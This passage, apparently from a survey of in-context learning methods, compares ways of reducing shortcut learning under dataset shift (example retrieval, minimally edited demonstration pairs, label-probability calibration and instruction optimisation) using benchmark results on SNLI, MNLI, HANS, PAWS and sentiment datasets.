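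Set-BSR may do well here because it can find QQP's rare counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut. A random pool of 44,000 pairs would contain roughly 30 of them, and a search for pairs resembling a scrambled question could retrieve them. Close matches are also unusually easy to find because this version of PAWS reuses Quora questions, so the gain might be smaller on the Wikipedia version.

On inference, Set-BSR raised GPT-4o's average on the four SNLI-based challenge sets by only 0.2 points and lowered its score on ANLI's second round from 61.05% to 58.69%. He and colleagues found that Set-BSR raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's SNLI accuracy from 71.9% to 77.4% but lowered its average on seven challenge sets from 61.4% to 59.5%. Simpler searches based on sentence vectors or shared words did even worse on the challenge sets. Searching SNLI for examples similar to a HANS sentence will return captions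 with similar words, which need not involve the same kind of inference.

### Pairs that differ by one small edit

Another way to supply counterexamples is to write them. *Comparable Demonstrations are Important in In-Context Learning* (2023) uses pairs of demonstrations in which a small edit reverses the label. An invented pair for sentiment analysis is "The plot kept me guessing until the end", labelled positive, and "The plot kept me yawning until the end", labelled negative. The topic, length and most of the words are the same in both, so none of them can predict the label.

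The experiments used gpt-3.5-turbo with demonstrations from SNLI and tested it on MNLI, with 500 items per dataset. These are the results with eight demonstrations, in % accuracy:

| Demonstrations | SNLI | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.5 | 70.9 | 73.9 |
| Most similar to the test item | 76.8 | 70.2 | 74.1 |
| Edited pairs, chosen at random | 75.6 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
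| Edited pairs, most similar | 77.1 | 74.2 | 76.1 |

Edited pairs beat random demonstrations on MNLI in all 12 comparisons, across three prompt lengths, although a single two-point gain on 500 items could easily be chance. They never lowered SNLI accuracy by more than 1.2 points. In sentiment analysis, with 12 demonstrations from IMDb, randomly chosen pairs raised accuracy on Amazon reviews from 85.4% to 90.8%, while choosing ordinary demonstrations by similarity lowered it from 85.4% to 81.6%.

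In the same study, the model had to describe the task after seeing four film reviews. With ordinary demonstrations, it sometimes described the task too narrowly, as judging reviews of comedies, or too broadly, as giving an overall evaluation. Edited pairs led to better descriptions. A user could run this check without labelled test items.

The prompt needs to include both the original and the edited version of each example. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, replacing original sentences with edited ones did more damage as the share of edited demonstrations grew. *Entangled by Design* (2026) makes a related argument about models that learn from tables of data in their context. As long as a cue correlates with the label in that data, the best predictor will use it, so the remedy has to break the correlation. One of the paper's methods makes a copy of each example with the same label but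 a different value of the cue.

For inference, it would make sense to keep the hypothesis and edit the premise. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small classifier reached 61.6% on SNLI using only the hypotheses. If the same hypothesis appears with two premises and two different labels, its wording alone can't predict the label. People wrote the edits for the 2023 experiments, but a language model can now write them, as it does for training data in the 2025 study. Edited pairs seem well suited to HANS and PAWS, but the 2023 study included neither.

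### Correcting the model's label probabilities

In *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) adjust the model's output rather than the prompt. They noticed that the topics of demonstrations can sway a model even when the labels are balanced. In one test, GPT-J labelled a news story about video games "business" after demonstrations about business and "sports" after demonstrations about sports, though the correct label was "technology".

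Their method, In-Context Calibration, first measures this tendency. It removes one of the *K* demonstrations from the prompt, treats it as a test item and records the model's label probabilities, *P*<sub>i</sub>. It repeats this with the words of that demonstration in random order to get *P*<sub>R(i)</sub>. After doing the same for every demonstration, it divides the probabilities for the real test item by the average:

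$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\; \frac{p(y \mid x, D)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\lambda P_i(y) + (1-\lambda)P_{R(i)}(y)\right)}$$

Suppose the model gives a test pair probabilities of 0.50 for entailment, 0.35 for neutral and 0.15 for contradiction, and its average probabilities over the demonstrations are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Dividing each probability by its average gives 0.83, 1.40 and 1.00, so the answer changes from entailment to neutral.

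On inference datasets, calibration raised GPT-J's average F1 from 0.33 to 0.49 with λ = 0.5, and to 0.51 without the shuffled versions. Shuffling helped in sentiment analysis, where single words carry more of the meaning. These gains are large, but the demonstrations always came from the test dataset, so the results don't show whether the method reduces the loss on a neighbouring dataset. For example, a correction based on SNLI captions may not suit HANS sentences. The method also needs the model's label probabilities, which providers of closed models often withhold.

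The method in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) requires even more access to the model, because it changes how sharply the model's attention focuses on parts of the prompt. The paper's language-model tests use wrongly labelled demonstrations as a stand-in for distribution shift.

### Rewriting the instruction for the new text

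Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, studied instructions without demonstrations. They started with APE, a program that has a language model propose instructions from labelled examples and then keeps the one that scores best. Before trying to improve APE, they measured how well its instructions transfer. With gpt-3.5-turbo, an instruction written from MNLI examples scored 45.4% on ANLI, compared with 46.0% for one written from ANLI examples. On HANS, an instruction written from RTE examples scored 67.2%, compared with 68.4% for one written from HANS examples.

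These two losses are equivalent to the losses measured for demonstrations, and each is about a point or less. The HANS comparison is especially useful because the experiments with demonstrations don't include one like it. It suggests that an instruction fitted to HANS would not have helped this model much.

Larger losses appeared in sentiment analysis and question answering, so Li and colleagues tested their own method there. It needs unlabelled text from the target dataset and has three steps:

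1. A model writes several instructions, each from a different part of the labelled source data.
2. It labels the target text with every instruction, and the method keeps only the items on which enough of the answers agree.
3. APE writes a final instruction from the source examples and the newly labelled target items together.

With a single instruction, the method raised accuracy on Flipkart customer reviews (the target) from 78.4% to 80.5% and lowered accuracy on Yelp reviews (the source) from 79.7% to 79.1%. A vote among several instructions reached 84.5% on Flipkart, compared with 81.3% for a vote among ordinary APE instructions. Between two sets of commonsense questions, the method gained 7.5 points on the target without losing accuracy on the source.

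The method depends on labelling the target text correctly. On DROP, where the answers were numbers in the source questions and phrases in the target questions, only 3.7% of the retained labels were correct. The final instruction scored 27.7 F1, while a handwritten one scored 37.1. A person who can describe the target may therefore do better than the program, which fits Hatanpää and colleagues' finding that a description can replace suitable demonstrations.

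*DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) optimises an instruction for the worst case among distributions close to the source, so it needs no target text. The tests cover rewriting, code debugging and translation.

### What each method needs

| Method | Labelled examples | Unlabelled target text | Label probabilities | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | The usual eight | No | No | Longer answers |
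| X-ICL | Eight, plus two or three with explanations | No | No | About twice the price |
| X²-ICL | As for X-ICL | No | No | About five times the price |
| Set-BSR | Up to 44,000 | No | No | A search for every test item |
| Edited pairs | A few, each with an edited version | No | No | None |
| In-Context Calibration | The usual eight | No | Yes | 16 extra runs per set of demonstrations |
| Instruction optimisation (Li and colleagues) | A small source sample | Yes | No | Many model calls beforehand |

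For a model that doesn't already reason, asking it to work step by step is the obvious first choice, since this takes little effort and no preparation. Honda and Oka tried it only on ANLI, so its effect on SNLI and QQP is unknown. Edited pairs also take little effort, and a user can combine them with the step-by-step request. Someone with 44,000 labelled examples could fine-tune a model instead of searching the examples for every item.

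Work from 2026 has not tested a new method on these dataset pairs. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) trains a model to predict whether a set of demonstrations will succeed, so that a program can sample sets and reject bad ones instead of searching for the best. Dikaios and colleagues argue against elaborate prompting. Their short prompts matched or beat published results for more complicated methods on MNLI, but only with MNLI's own demonstrations. Elaborate methods could still help when the demonstrations come from another dataset.
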